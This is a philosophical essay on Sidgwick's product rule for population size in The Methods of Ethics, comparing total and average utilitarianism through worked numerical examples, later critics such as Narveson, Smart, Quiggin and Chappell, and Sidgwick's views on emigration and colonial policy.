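# Sidgwick on Population: Total or Average Happiness in The Methods of Ethics

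## The question Sidgwick asked

According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that brings about the most happiness for everyone it affects. Some acts change how many people there will be. A government that pays parents to have children changes both the number of people and how happy they are. A utilitarian then has to decide whether a larger population is better if its members are less happy on average. Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), an English moral philosopher, asked this question in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). His answer, the product rule, is that the best population size is the one that maximizes the number of people multiplied by their average happiness.

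The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) judges his book to be the culmination of the classical utilitarian tradition of Jeremy Bentham and of James and John Stuart Mill. By a "method of ethics", Sidgwick meant a rational procedure for working out what one ought to do, and he examined three that he found mixed together in ordinary moral thinking. An egoist aims at his own greatest happiness. An intuitionist holds that we can see that some kinds of action, such as keeping a promise, are right without considering their further consequences. A utilitarian aims at the happiness of all. When critics took him to be attacking egoism and intuitionism on behalf of utilitarianism, he protested, in *A Supplement to the First Edition of the Methods of Ethics* (1877), that he was no more convinced that it was reasonable to pursue happiness generally than to pursue one's own. The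 population passage comes in Book IV, where he is still explaining what utilitarianism means and has not yet turned to its proof, so the product rule is primarily a claim about what a utilitarian must accept.

### The passage, step by step

The final text of the *Methods of Ethics* is the seventh edition, published in 1907, after Sidgwick's death. In Book IV, chapter 1, section 2 of that edition, Sidgwick begins by defining greatest happiness as "the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain", where any amount of pain cancels an equal amount of pleasure. The definition requires that all pleasures and pains lie on one scale, so that every feeling has some quantity, positive, negative or perhaps zero, and we can weigh it "at least roughly" against any other. Sidgwick dealt with objections to this assumption in Book II and does not reopen them here. He argues that nobody can talk of maximum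 happiness without it, because trying to maximize a sum of things that have no common measure would be "a mathematical absurdity".

The same holds for whole lives. If a life contains 60 units of pleasure and 20 of pain, its happiness is 40; if it contains 60 of each, it is at the zero level, where pleasure and pain balance exactly. For most purposes a utilitarian hardly needs to know where zero lies, because it is enough to know that one course makes people happier than another. But zero matters for questions of population, because an extra person adds to total happiness if that person's life is above zero and reduces it if below.

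Sidgwick next asked whose happiness counts. He followed Bentham and Mill in including every being that can feel pleasure or pain, and thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave any of them out. He admitted that an animal's pleasures are hard to compare with a man's, but said the difficulty is no worse for utilitarians than for any other moralist who is unwilling to disregard animals altogether. He also counted future people equally, because the date at which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness". Posterity should weigh less with us only to the extent that we are less certain how our acts will affect it, or whether it will exist at all.

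That last qualification raises the population question, because "we can to some extent influence the number of future human (or sentient) beings". Based on the evidence he considered, Sidgwick assumed that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain. If average happiness does not fall as numbers grow, utilitarianism then directs us to make the number "as great as possible". The harder case is when growth lowers the average. Sidgwick wrote that this case raises a point that has "never been formally noticed" and that many utilitarians seem to have "substantially overlooked".

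Sidgwick argues that if utilitarianism takes as its end "happiness on the whole, and not any individual's happiness", except as an element of that whole, and if the additional people are on balance happy, then we must weigh what they gain against what everyone else loses. Suppose that 100 people live at an average of 10 units above zero, and that growth would produce 150 people at an average of 8. The 50 newcomers would gain 8 units each, or 400 in total, while the original 100 would lose 2 each, or 200 in total, so the growth would be an improvement. Total happiness would rise from 1,000 units (100 times 10) to 1,200 (150 times 8). Sidgwick therefore concludes that, "strictly conceived", the point up to which we should encourage population to grow is where "the product formed by multiplying the number of persons living" by their average happiness "reaches its maximum", rather than where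 average happiness is greatest.

### Why the choice could go unmade

On the total view, the better population is the one with the greater sum of happiness, while on the average view it is the one with more happiness per person. In the example, the population of 150 is therefore better on the total view, and the population of 100 is better on the average view.

If the number of people stays at 100, however, the two views agree. An average of 10 gives a total of 1,000 and an average of 8 gives a total of 800, so 10 is better on either view. The same is true for any fixed number of people. If *n* is the number of people and *a* is their average happiness, the total is *n* × *a*. When *n* is the same in both outcomes, *n* × *a*₁ is greater than *n* × *a*₂ exactly when *a*₁ is greater than *a*₂. A utilitarian judging a prison regime or the duty to keep promises can usually treat the number of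 people as fixed, and so doesn't need to choose between the two views.

The total and average views also differ in Sidgwick's easy case. A population of 150 people with an average happiness of 10 has half again as much total happiness as a population of 100 with the same average, but on the average view neither is better. So Sidgwick had already taken the total view when he said it "seems clear" that a utilitarian should want the larger number, one sentence before he said there was a difficulty. His justification for that view is a separate matter, which depends on how he read "happiness on the whole".

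Utilitarians could repeat their usual slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number," without facing this question. The slogan contains two superlatives, which can't both be satisfied when more people means less happiness for each, and it doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. "Greatest number" may not even refer to the size of the population, since in debates about a fixed group of people one would naturally take it to mean that as many of them as possible should have a share.

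In 1874 Sidgwick came to the population question by examining the slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". He had already defined "greatest happiness", but he thought "greatest number" too vague for scientific use and began by asking, "Number of what?" He then raised animals, posterity and the size of future populations as three things the words left undetermined. In the second edition he replaced the slogan with the greatest amount of happiness "on the whole". He explained in the *Supplement* that he had shortened a "cumbrous phrase" by leaving out "of the greatest number", as the phrase's own author had eventually advised. His explanation did not mention population, but the new wording has only one superlative, which makes it easier for a reader who meets the population question there to see which quantity Sidgwick meant to maximize.

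### What changed between the editions

*The Methods of Ethics* went through seven editions, which the 1907 printing dates to 1874, 1877, 1884, 1890, 1893, 1901 and 1907. The product rule was already in the first edition, where the argument is on pages 385 and 386 and the table of contents puts the issue as a question: "is it Total or Average Happiness that we seek to make a maximum?" The *Supplement*, which Sidgwick meant to contain all the important changes of the second edition, includes no new passage on population. Sidgwick's analytical contents of 1907 repeat the question word for word.

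Sidgwick did revise the passage around the rule, and one revision corrected an error. In the first edition (1874), he said without qualification that if average happiness stays the same, a utilitarian should want as many people as possible. That is false if the average is below zero, since adding people at the same level of misery makes the total worse. He later fixed this by adding the assumption that life is on average happy. The assumption is not in the *Supplement* either, so he probably added it after 1877, unless he thought the change too slight to record.

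He also changed the rule's wording, from the point up to which population ought to be "allowed" to increase in 1874 to the point up to which it ought to be "encouraged" to increase by 1907. The arithmetic is the same with either word. But in writing "allowed", Sidgwick seems to picture a population that grows by itself and to be asking where the growth should stop, while "encouraged" suits a state that may have to promote births.

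His complaint against the political economists changed more than that. In a separate sentence of the first edition, he wrote that members of the school of Malthus "often appear to assume" that no increase in numbers can be right if it lowers average happiness at all. In the later text, they often appear to assume that population should grow to the point where the average is highest. These doctrines differ slightly. Someone could reject all growth that lowers the average without wanting an overcrowded country to shrink, whereas a person who held the average view would count the shrinkage as an improvement if it made the remaining people happier. Only the later wording explicitly attributes the average view to the Malthusians, though Sidgwick still qualified the attribution with "appears".

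### Had nobody noticed?

Sidgwick claimed that nobody had formally noticed the point and that economists of Malthus's school often took the average for granted. The earlier literature supports the first claim if we read "formally" strictly, but the second is harder to defend.

William Paley, a Church of England clergyman, was for a time much better known as a utilitarian than Bentham, and Cambridge made his *Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) part of its curriculum. Hollander (1989), in *Malthus and Utilitarianism with Special Reference to the Essay on Population*, quotes the central passage of its chapter on population, in which Paley says that we can add to a people's happiness only by increasing "the number of the percipients, or the pleasures of their perceptions". Sidgwick multiplies these same two factors. Paley also held that, within certain limits, happiness varies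 with numbers alone, so that "twice the number of inhabitants will produce double the quantity of happiness". He saw that comfort and numbers can conflict, since a taste for luxuries stimulates production but also holds population down. But he took it as obvious that a statesman should aim at the sum of happiness, and he did not present average happiness as an alternative that a utilitarian might prefer.

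In a briefer remark quoted by Hollander, Bentham called an increase of population desirable because it increases "the beings susceptible of enjoyment" and the number who can serve in defence, though he held that population can never outrun the means of subsistence. Counting additional people capable of enjoyment as a gain in themselves is reasoning on the total view, because on the average view more people at the same level of enjoyment are no gain. Bentham, too, did not address the case in which enjoyment falls as population grows.

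John Q's blog post *Utilitarianism* (2026), subtitled "it all went wrong with Sidgwick", contrasts Sidgwick with the early utilitarians as part of a critique of pro-natalism. But if the mistake was to treat extra happy people as extra good, Paley made it eighty-nine years before the *Methods*.

In his *First Essay on Population* (1798), Thomas Robert Malthus took it as obvious that population must always stay at the level of the means of subsistence, and asked what keeps it there. That question is about causes, and one can answer it without deciding which size of population is best. His scattered remarks on happiness suggest both average and total standards. He rejected Paley's use of population size as the measure of a nation's happiness, by one account as early as 1796. He also wrote that if every country breeds up to some point of distress, the happiest country will be the one where that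 distress is least, which sounds like a judgement about how the typical person fares. Yet when he attacked the poor laws, the system of parish relief, he argued that without them "the aggregate mass of happiness among the common people" would have been much greater, which is a claim about total happiness.

Malthus's interpreters have split along these lines. His biographer, James Bonar, thought that Malthus wanted a large population as well as great happiness, and would rather have "a little happiness for each of many individuals" than a great deal for a few. Hollander thinks this goes too far. He reads the remark on the poor laws as a preference for a smaller population at good wages over a larger one at poor wages, and doubts that Malthus would have accepted any population growth that lowered living standards.

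Even if Hollander is right, that does not show that Malthus held the average view. Suppose we compare 100 people at an average happiness of 10 with 150 poor people at an average of 2. The totals are 1,000 and 300, so the smaller population is better on both views. Malthus was writing about hunger and early death, where lives may come close to zero or fall below it, and in those conditions a believer in the total will oppose growth as firmly as a believer in the average. To know which view he held, we would need his judgment of a larger population that was somewhat poorer but still comfortable, and he does not give it in any of these remarks.

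John Stuart Mill, who was both a utilitarian and a Malthusian, would be the best test of Sidgwick's complaint. But Hollander finds him conceding only that a country may need a large population relative to its neighbours' for defence, which one can accept whether one aims at total or average happiness.

Sidgwick's complaint against the Malthusians therefore plausibly describes how they talked, but it does not show that they had a theory of the average. His claim to be first is better supported. Paley and Bentham had reasoned from total happiness, and Malthus had used the language of both views, but none of them presented total and average happiness as alternatives and observed that maximizing each can require a different population size. Four authors are only part of the literature before 1874, so an earlier statement may still turn up.

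## Choosing between total and average happiness

Sidgwick gave his reason for maximizing total happiness in a single sentence of Book IV. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The ultimate end of action is happiness on the whole.
2. Each person's happiness counts only as an element of that whole.
3. If we add people whose lives are above the zero level, their happiness is an element of the whole too.
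4. Therefore we must weigh the happiness that the additional people gain against the happiness that everyone else loses.

Sidgwick stated the first two premises and the conclusion but left the reader to supply the third premise. He had defended the first two some thirty pages earlier, in Book III, chapter 13. The product rule follows because total happiness rises as long as the gain is larger than the loss.

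### From one life to all lives

In that chapter Sidgwick looked for moral principles that are self-evident without being empty. "I ought to keep my promises" did not qualify, because on reflection he found that it needed a justification. One principle that did qualify is about a single life. A person's good on the whole is a quantity made up of the goods of successive moments, so it is unreasonable to care more about one moment than another merely because it comes sooner, though we may prefer a present good because it is more certain.

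Sidgwick then built universal good in the same way, "by comparison and integration" of the goods of all individuals, with persons as its parts just as moments are the parts of a life. Two further principles seemed to him self-evident. The first is that, from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case. The second is that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, so far as he can attain it, and not at a particular part of it. Together these make up Rational Benevolence. Chapter 14 adds that happiness is the only ultimate good, so universal good is happiness on the whole. This gives Sidgwick the first two premises of the population argument.

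Sidgwick thought Rational Benevolence filled a gap in Mill's proof of utilitarianism. Mill had argued that because each person's happiness is good for that person, the happiness of all must be good for all of them taken together. Sidgwick objected that if each person desires a different part of the general happiness, it doesn't follow that anyone desires the whole. He also argued against egoism by comparison with a single life. If an egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, we can also ask him why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. Sidgwick admitted that this argument works against an egoist who claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, but not against one who says only that his own happiness is the end for him.

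According to the preface to the second edition, chapter 13 originally contained only comments on other moralists, and Sidgwick added a direct statement of his own opinions in 1877. Readers in 1874 therefore had the product rule without his own statement of the principles behind it.

### From impartiality to addition

Suppose we take the comparison with a single life literally. Sixty years at 10 units of happiness a year come to 600 units, and eighty years at an average of 8 come to 640. If the good of a life is the sum of its moments, the longer life is better. This is the product rule with years in place of people. It is fairly plausible, since someone who wanted the highest average would have to hope to die before a retirement that was pleasant but slightly less so than the years before it.

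But the extra twenty years go to someone who already exists and would otherwise miss out on them, whereas nobody misses out if we don't create an extra person. Sidgwick's principle about time doesn't cover this difference, since it forbids favouring one moment over another but doesn't specify how many moments there should be.

Rational Benevolence has the same limit. If two people swap levels of happiness, the total and the average stay the same. In a population of *n* people, one more unit of happiness adds 1 to the total and 1/*n* to the average, whoever gets it. Both views are therefore impartial in the sense that one person's good matters no more than another's.

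On the average view, the value of helping someone depends on how many other people there are. Grill (2023) accepts that this is awkward in *The Sum of Averages*, a modern defence of averaging that starts from Sidgwick's passage. If we discovered that the present population was twice as large as we had supposed, an improvement to some people's lives would be worth half what we had thought. Grill finds that implausible for people who already exist, though not for people in the distant future. But the average view still treats people impartially, because the discovery would halve the value of benefits to everyone alike.

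Saying that the end is happiness on the whole "and not any individual's happiness" also doesn't exclude the average, because an average isn't any individual's happiness. Grill calls the average "a truly collective property of a population", and argues that a high average shows that a population is flourishing, whereas a large total may show only that the population is big. Someone who agreed with Grill could accept Sidgwick's first premise and read it as being about the average.

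Sidgwick's idea that good is an amount that grows as we add parts rules out the average. A footnote at the end of Book III equates happiness with the "sum of pleasures", and if happiness on the whole is a sum, his argument is valid. But then the total view is already part of his first premise and doesn't come from impartiality. The total view gets more support from his principle that we should aim at good generally, since a world with an additional happy life arguably contains more good. But an opponent will dispute whether it contains more good in the sense that gives us a reason to create that life.

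The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart raised the issue again in the twentieth century and credited the point to his friend A. G. N. Flew. In his part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Smart asked readers to compare a universe of one million happy beings with a universe of two million equally happy beings. Average happiness is the same in both. Smart could not help preferring the larger universe, but he had no proof to offer and did not know how to argue with somebody who felt otherwise.

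### Narveson's alternative

Jan Narveson, answering an earlier printing of Smart's question from 1961, thought that a preference for the larger universe was a matter of taste and so not open to argument. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) discussed the stock objection that utilitarianism obliges us to have as many children as possible, provided that they would be happy on balance. He agreed that a birth can be good or bad because of its effects on other people, such as the parents, but denied that the child's own happiness could ever create a duty to have the child.

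Narveson argued that, for a utilitarian, every duty exists for somebody's sake, so we must be able to say whose happiness our act would change. If a couple have a happy child and nobody else is affected, nobody's happiness has increased, because the child didn't exist before and so can't be happier than before.

He illustrated the mistake with an imaginary country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise because a city of very happy Martians will join the country. If there are 100 Fervians at 10 units each and 100 Martians at 20, the average in Fervia will rise from 10 to 15. But none of the original Fervians will be better off, because the king has only changed the group over which he takes the average. The example is an objection to the average view as much as to the total view.

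This reasoning rests on the person-affecting view, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The view undermines Sidgwick's conclusion because he counts the happiness of added people as a "gain". When 100 people at 10 units become 150 at 8, Sidgwick weighs the 400 units that the newcomers enjoy against the 200 that the others lose. Narveson would reply that the newcomers have gained nothing, because there is no earlier or alternative state in which they were worse off, and so nothing outweighs the loss of 200.

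Sidgwick could drop the word and keep most of his argument, which needs only the claim that the larger population contains 400 units of happiness that would not otherwise exist, and that this is good from the point of view of the universe. The disagreement is therefore about why happiness matters. Narveson holds that we owe happiness to people. He compares this to promising, where we have a duty to keep the promises we make but no duty to make as many as we can. Sidgwick treats happiness as an end to bring about, and on that view the comparison with promises fails.

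Narveson thought it wrong to have a child who would be miserable. This looks inconsistent, since if being born can't make someone better off, it can't make someone worse off either, as Narveson conceded. He explained that some duties are conditional, such as "if anyone is suffering, relieve it". People can't break this duty by not having a child, but they do break it by having a child whose misery they can't relieve. The same logic applies to "if anyone exists, make him as happy as possible", which we break whenever we have a child who will be less than perfectly happy. Narveson saw this and doubted that utilitarians have any such duty. The asymmetry between happy and miserable children therefore depends on which duties we start with. Someone who holds the total view starts with a duty to bring about the most happiness possible, and breaks it by not having a child who would be happy if the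 birth would make nobody else worse off.

Much later, Narveson summarized his main point by saying that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy, but not to making happy people.

### Did Sidgwick merely assert the total view?

In January 2026 the economist John Quiggin, who blogs as John Q, accused Sidgwick of having taken utilitarianism off course. According to Quiggin, the classical utilitarians cared about the present population and the children who would actually be born, but not about "hypothetical additional people" who might raise the total. Sidgwick then brought in those people by assertion, in a rigorous style and an authoritative tone that made his version the standard one. (Quiggin's post at first included a third quotation from Sidgwick, on a different subject, which he withdrew when he could not find it in the book. The population passage is genuine.)

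The charge that Sidgwick asserts the total view without arguing for it is nearly right about the paragraph in Book IV. There he says what follows if happiness on the whole is the end, and he says nothing about the average view except that economists often assume it. The charge is unfair to the book as a whole, because Sidgwick argues at length in Book III for aiming at universal good. But the complaint is sound on one point, since he never separately defends the step from impartial concern to a sum of happiness that grows with the number of people.

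The charge that Sidgwick broke with Bentham and Mill is weaker. Quiggin's main evidence is that they and their circle favoured limiting population. He cites Francis Place, who published information about contraception in 1822 at considerable legal risk. But they expected unchecked growth to reduce most people to subsistence, so their opposition to it, like Malthus's, is consistent with maximizing either total or average happiness. Narveson gives Quiggin some support by reading the slogan about the greatest number as "if a person exists, he should be as happy as possible", which gives no reason to add anyone. Yet Mill described the utilitarian standard as "the greatest amount of happiness altogether", a phrase Sidgwick quotes in Book III. This shows that Sidgwick did not invent the idea of maximizing an amount of happiness, although Mill was contrasting that amount with the agent's own happiness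 and may not have been thinking about additional people.

In the comments on John Quiggin's post, the political philosopher Chris Bertram attacked Quiggin's distinction between the children who will actually be born and hypothetical people. He argued that there is no clear line between them, because anyone who will be born might not have been, had people or governments chosen differently. Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay parents an allowance. The allowance would affect when couples conceive, and a child conceived in March is not the child they would have had in June. The government can't first list the children who will be born and then ask which policy is better for them, since the list depends on the policy.

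Bertram's point is also a problem for Narveson. One policy might lead to a next generation of 100 people with 10 units of happiness each, and another to 100 different people with 5 each. Nobody in the second group would be worse off than they would otherwise have been, because under the first policy they would not have existed. If an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, the first policy is no better than the second for the next generation, yet it is better on both the total and average views. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) raise this objection in their textbook chapter *Population Ethics* and add another, which compares an empty world with one where nearly everyone has an excellent life but a few people have a disease that makes life not worth living. If the miserable lives count against a world and the excellent ones count for nothing, the empty world is better.

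Quiggin answered Bertram with the example of parents deciding whether to have another child. He argued that they should compare the family with the child to the family without it. They should count the child equally with everyone else if it is born, but they need not give any weight to a child who will never be born.

This is a sensible rule about whom to count, but it is compatible with both the total and the average view. Suppose two parents and their only child have 10 units of happiness each. If the parents had a second child, that child would have 8 units and the other three would have 9 each. Counting only the people in each family, the total rises from 30 to 35 and the average falls from 10 to 8.75. Someone who holds the total view also follows the rule, because he counts only three people in the smaller family. To conclude that the parents should stop at one child, Quiggin needs the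 average view, or a person-affecting view on which the second child's 8 units don't offset the 3 units that the others lose.

Bertram replied that one can't rescue utilitarianism by restricting its scope whenever its conclusions look absurd. He thought Sidgwick had followed the argument honestly, and that its conclusion was a reason to reject utilitarianism altogether. Quiggin accepted a theory of limited scope, and thought the search for a fully general one was a nineteenth-century mistake.

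Richard Chappell, who co-wrote the textbook chapter, defended Sidgwick's conclusion more directly in a passage that another commenter quoted under Quiggin's post. Chappell argues that when we see a happy child, we should be glad that the child exists, not merely that the child is happy rather than unhappy. If the child's existence is good now, he says, then the prospect of it was also good before the child was conceived. Quiggin responded that parents can reasonably say they would have fewer children if they had their time again, yet not regret any of the ones they have. Parents do feel this way, but their love for particular children may explain the feeling without settling which family would have been better. Chappell's argument gives a reason for premise 3 that Sidgwick left out, but it will persuade only those who think that the good we are glad about in an existing child could have been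 a reason to create that child.

### Adding lives to an average

The average view also has difficulties. Suppose that ten people live in torment at −100 units each, and that we can add ten more at −80 without affecting the first ten. The average rises from −100 to −90, so the average view implies that creating ten tormented people improves the world, even though the total falls from −1,000 to −1,800. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill give a version with one sufferer and a million newcomers, adapted from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

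Suppose that ten people live at 10 units of happiness each, and that ten more would live at 8 without affecting anyone else. Adding them would raise the total from 100 to 180 but lower the average from 10 to 9, so on the average view it would be worse if these ten good lives came into being.

If we add *m* people with average happiness *b* to *n* people with average happiness *a*, and nobody else is affected, the total changes by *m* × *b* and the average changes by *m* × (*b* − *a*) / (*n* + *m*). The total therefore rises if *b* is above zero, but whether the average rises depends only on whether *b* is greater than *a*, not on whether it is above zero.

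As a result, adding a miserable person can be better on the average view than adding many happy ones. Suppose 100 people each have a happiness level of 10. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 9.8, but adding 100 people at 8 lowers it to 9. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, although Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill point out that the name is misleading here, because both additions make things worse on the average view and adding the miserable person is only the less bad of the two.

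Some objections to averaging are easier to meet. Critics have said that if we want a high average, we should welcome the early death of anyone less happy than most. Grill answers that we should average over whole lives. Suppose two people would have lifetime totals of 100 and 60 units of happiness, an average of 80. If the second dies early with only 40, that life still counts, and the average drops to 70.

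Parfit also objects that if we average over everyone who ever lives, whether it is good to have a child today depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Grill would avoid this by averaging separately over the people born in each year and then adding the yearly averages. But Grill concedes that this revision doesn't avoid the sadistic conclusion. It doesn't help with the torment case either, if all twenty sufferers are born in the same year.

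These cases are a strong reason to prefer the total view to the average view, but they don't refute Narveson. He would also forbid creating the ten people at −80. He would deny only that creating the ten people at 8 makes the world better, so someone who shares his view will not take the second case as evidence for Sidgwick.

Smart thought the choice between total and average happiness would seldom matter in practice, because the most effective way to increase either is usually to increase the other. This is plausible for most utilitarian decisions, and it can hold for births as well. John Q later observed that if children are as happy as everyone else and also benefit other people, having more of them raises both the total and the average. The two views diverge when the children make others less happy, since the total can keep rising until that loss becomes large, while the average falls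 at once. Smart named birth control as a subject where the difference might matter. He thought a utilitarian who valued the total could still have strong arguments for birth control, but would need more of them than one who valued the average.

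## Working out the best population size

To see how the product rule works, suppose an imaginary country could have between 1 million and 6 million people, and we know how far above the zero level their average happiness would be at each size.

| Population (millions) | Average happiness | Total happiness (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
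| 6 | 2 | 12 |

Average happiness is highest at 2 million people, so the country should have that many on the average view. Total happiness is highest at 4 million, so that is the best size on the total view, although each person would then have 6 units of happiness instead of 8.

The average rises at first because a larger population can divide its work better, and it falls later because land and other resources run short. The economist Eric Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta’s Birth and Death*, recommends this pattern over the usual assumption that each extra worker adds less than the one before. If the average fell from the first person, the average view would favour as few people as possible, which Maskin calls absurd.

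Sidgwick's own weighing of gains against losses gives the same answer as the totals. If the population grows from 3 to 4 million, the million newcomers have 6 units each, a gain of 6 million. The other 3 million people drop from 7 units to 6, a loss of 3 million, so growth is an improvement. If the population grows from 4 to 5 million, the million newcomers have 4 units each, a gain of 4 million, but the other 4 million people lose 2 units each, a loss of 8 million. The country should therefore stop at 4 million, even though the next million people would have lives well above zero.

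For small changes, growth raises total happiness as long as a 1 per cent rise in numbers lowers the average by less than 1 per cent. Growth should stop where the average falls by 1 per cent too. If *n* people have average happiness *a*, the total *n* × *a* changes at the rate *a* + *n* × (d*a*/d*n*) as *n* grows. This rate is zero when *a*, the happiness of one more person, equals the combined loss to the *n* people already there. The steps in the table are too large for the percentages to match exactly, since a 25 per cent rise in numbers leaves the total unchanged if the average falls by 20 per cent. Going from 4 to 5 million is a 25 per cent rise, but it lowers the average by 33 per cent, so the total falls.

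The test also explains why the best population size on the total view is never smaller than on the average view when people's happiness is above zero. At the size where average happiness peaks, adding one more person barely lowers the others' happiness, so the total is still rising.

### Where zero lies

A percentage of average happiness means nothing until we know where zero is. Suppose we put zero too low, and everyone is really 4 units less happy than the table shows. The averages become 2, 4, 3, 2, 0 and −2, and the totals, in millions, become 2, 8, 9, 8, 0 and −12. The total is now highest at 3 million people instead of 4 million, while the average is still highest at 2 million.

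Subtracting 4 units from every average leaves the averages in the same order, but it lowers the smallest population's total by 4 million and the largest's by 24 million. Ranking the six sizes by total happiness therefore requires knowing where zero lies, while ranking them by average happiness does not. If everyone were 9 units less happy than in the table, all six totals would be negative, and on the total view it would be best to have no people at all.

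Sidgwick therefore needed a reason to think that life is on average happy, which he knew "thoughtful persons" had denied. He appealed to how people behave. Most people, he wrote, "certainly act as if death were one of the worst of evils", both for themselves and for those they love, and criminal justice rests on a similar assumption.

This evidence is weaker than Sidgwick made it sound, partly because of his own views. In Book I, he had argued that people desire many things besides their own pleasure, so someone could dread death without expecting more pleasure than pain from staying alive. In Book III, he noted that people commonly judge suicide to be absolutely wrong, which gives the unhappy a reason to go on living that is unrelated to happiness. We also dread the deaths of people we love partly because of what we ourselves would lose. A state that uses death as its heaviest punishment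 is relying on the fear of death, so its practice adds little evidence beyond that fear.

A life can also be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. A man might have had 30 more units of pain than pleasure so far, and expect 10 more units of pleasure than pain in his remaining years. He has good reason to avoid death, but his whole life comes to −20, and we must count the whole life when we ask whether one more person would add to total happiness.

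Sidgwick gave a second reason for optimism in Book II, where he denied that our normal state is a perfectly neutral feeling, which he called the "hedonistic zero". In his experience, ordinary activities often bring moderate pleasure, alternating with nearly neutral states. This is more direct evidence than the fear of death, since it concerns how life feels. But he limited the claim to people who are healthy and free of pain and "irksome toil", and many people in 1874 were not.

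Even if both arguments succeed, they show only that the average is above zero. The product rule also depends on how far above zero it is. At 3 million people, the average is 7 in the original table and 3 in the lowered one. Both are positive, but the population should grow only in the first case.

Later writers have set zero elsewhere. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, John Broome (1996) sets it at the well-being of someone who spends an entire life in a coma. He adds that the level below which a life stops being good need not be zero. For Sidgwick the two levels are the same, because only happiness counts and a life without feeling contains neither pleasure nor pain.

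### Rough figures and equal totals

Immediately after stating the product rule, Sidgwick admitted that it has "a certain air of absurdity" to common sense. He was worried about false precision, not conceding that the rule favours crowded and unpleasant worlds, as a reader who knows the later debate might think. Nobody can measure average happiness to a decimal place, so it seems ridiculous to talk of multiplying it by the number of people and finding the maximum. He replied that rough reasoning should still be as accurate as the case allows, and that we are more likely to achieve this if we keep in mind the exact calculation we would make if we could.

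The invented country supports his point. Suppose each average in the table could be wrong by 1 unit either way. The total could then be anything from 18 to 24 million at 3 million people, 20 to 28 million at 4 million, and 15 to 25 million at 5 million. These ranges overlap, so we could no longer say which of the three sizes was best. But we could still rule out 1, 2 and 6 million, including the size with the highest average, because their totals could not be higher than 18 million, and the total at 4 million would be at least 20 million.

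Sidgwick also used the roughness of our estimates to explain why equality matters. Under the product rule, only total happiness counts, not how people share it. Four million people with 6 units each have 24 million units, and so do 2 million people with 10 units each and 2 million with 2. Sidgwick thought that exact ties like this would hardly ever occur if we could measure happiness precisely. Because we can't, we will often be unable to tell which of two totals is larger, and then we need another way to choose. He proposed equality, which he thought was the only principle of distribution that needs no special justification, since it is reasonable to treat people alike unless there is a reason not to.

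Sidgwick considers equality only at this point because his end is happiness on the whole. If the better-off half of the country could have 11 units instead of 10 while the others stayed at 2, the total would be 26 million, and he would have to prefer that to 6 units for everyone. If he refused, he would be treating equality as a second end, worth some loss of happiness. He also discusses equality only among "the same number of persons", so he doesn't tell us how to choose between 3 million people at 8 units and 4 million at 6.

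A utilitarian still has reason to care how wealth is distributed. If an extra pound adds more to a poor person's happiness than to a rich person's, moving it from rich to poor raises total happiness, so a utilitarian can favour the transfer without needing a tie-breaker.

### Population policy in *The Elements of Politics*

Sidgwick returned to population as a practical matter in *The Elements of Politics* (1891), a treatise on what governments should do and how they should be organized. He again judged legislation by the happiness of the persons affected, and he emphasized that these included "those who are to live hereafter".

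In chapter 18, section 6, Sidgwick discusses whether a state should pay for its citizens to emigrate. He says that emigration stimulates population growth at home, which partly makes up for the people who leave, though untrained minds assume that each emigrant reduces the country's population by one. If the English government paid for passages to America or Australia, the number of people of English birth in the two countries together would grow considerably faster. So a government has to judge whether that growth is desirable in itself before deciding on a permanent scheme.

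Sidgwick gives different answers for growth at home and growth through emigration. Leaving emigration aside, he reports general agreement that a government that tried to increase the population of a country as full as England or France would take on "too great and dangerous a responsibility", because the average quality of life might fall. But he objects to measures that would restrict population "in the present condition of the world", on the assumption that more human life, as lived in civilized countries, is a good. On the same assumption, he thinks the population growth stimulated by organized emigration would benefit humanity. He makes an exception where larger numbers bring more disease or physical discomfort.

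The warning about England and France can be consistent with aiming at total happiness, though it may look like the average view that Sidgwick had criticized in the *Methods*. A cautious government that aims at the total may not trust itself to judge whether the newcomers' happiness would outweigh the others' loss. In the invented country, for example, a government that aimed for 4 million people and ended up with 6 million would halve the total happiness.

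Emigration is an easier case because Sidgwick expected it to improve the average condition of people in the colony and the mother country combined, so someone who held the average view could also support it. But Sidgwick also counts the additional people as a benefit. This is the reasoning behind the product rule, although he doesn't multiply anything and his whole conclusion is conditional.

Sidgwick doubted that the states of western Europe, burdened with armies and war debts, would spend much on emigration that brought them no return. He thought their governments should mostly provide information, prevent fraud by emigration agents and regulate the ships. He found the case for sending people to a state's own territories stronger, but still expected a new colony to cost the treasury more than it brought in.

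The benefit to humanity also depends on whom one counts, because people already lived on the land meant for the emigrants. Sidgwick describes such regions as "uninhabited except by savage tribes", and he refers to settling "unoccupied land" while listing relations with the "aborigines" among the tasks involved. He writes of superior and inferior races and assumes that European civilization will and should expand.

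Sidgwick gives the ultimate end of colonial policy as the aggregate happiness of everyone concerned, "civilised and uncivilised", and says that settlers owe full compensation for the land and hunting they take. But he allows compulsory transfer of hunting grounds to farming, comparing it to running a railway through a farmer's land. When he counts the growth from emigration as a gain in section 6, he doesn't subtract the losses of the people already living on the settled land. By his own rule he should have, since their deaths and misery reduce the total as much as anyone's.

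David Miller, in *The Political Philosophy of Henry Sidgwick*, finds a similar gap throughout Sidgwick's book. Sidgwick accepts in the abstract that a state should consider everyone it affects, but according to Miller he settles almost every practical question from the nation's point of view. He even includes the colonizing people's pride among the benefits of conquest. A utilitarian has to count that pride, but also the humiliation of the conquered.

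### Edgeworth and the economists

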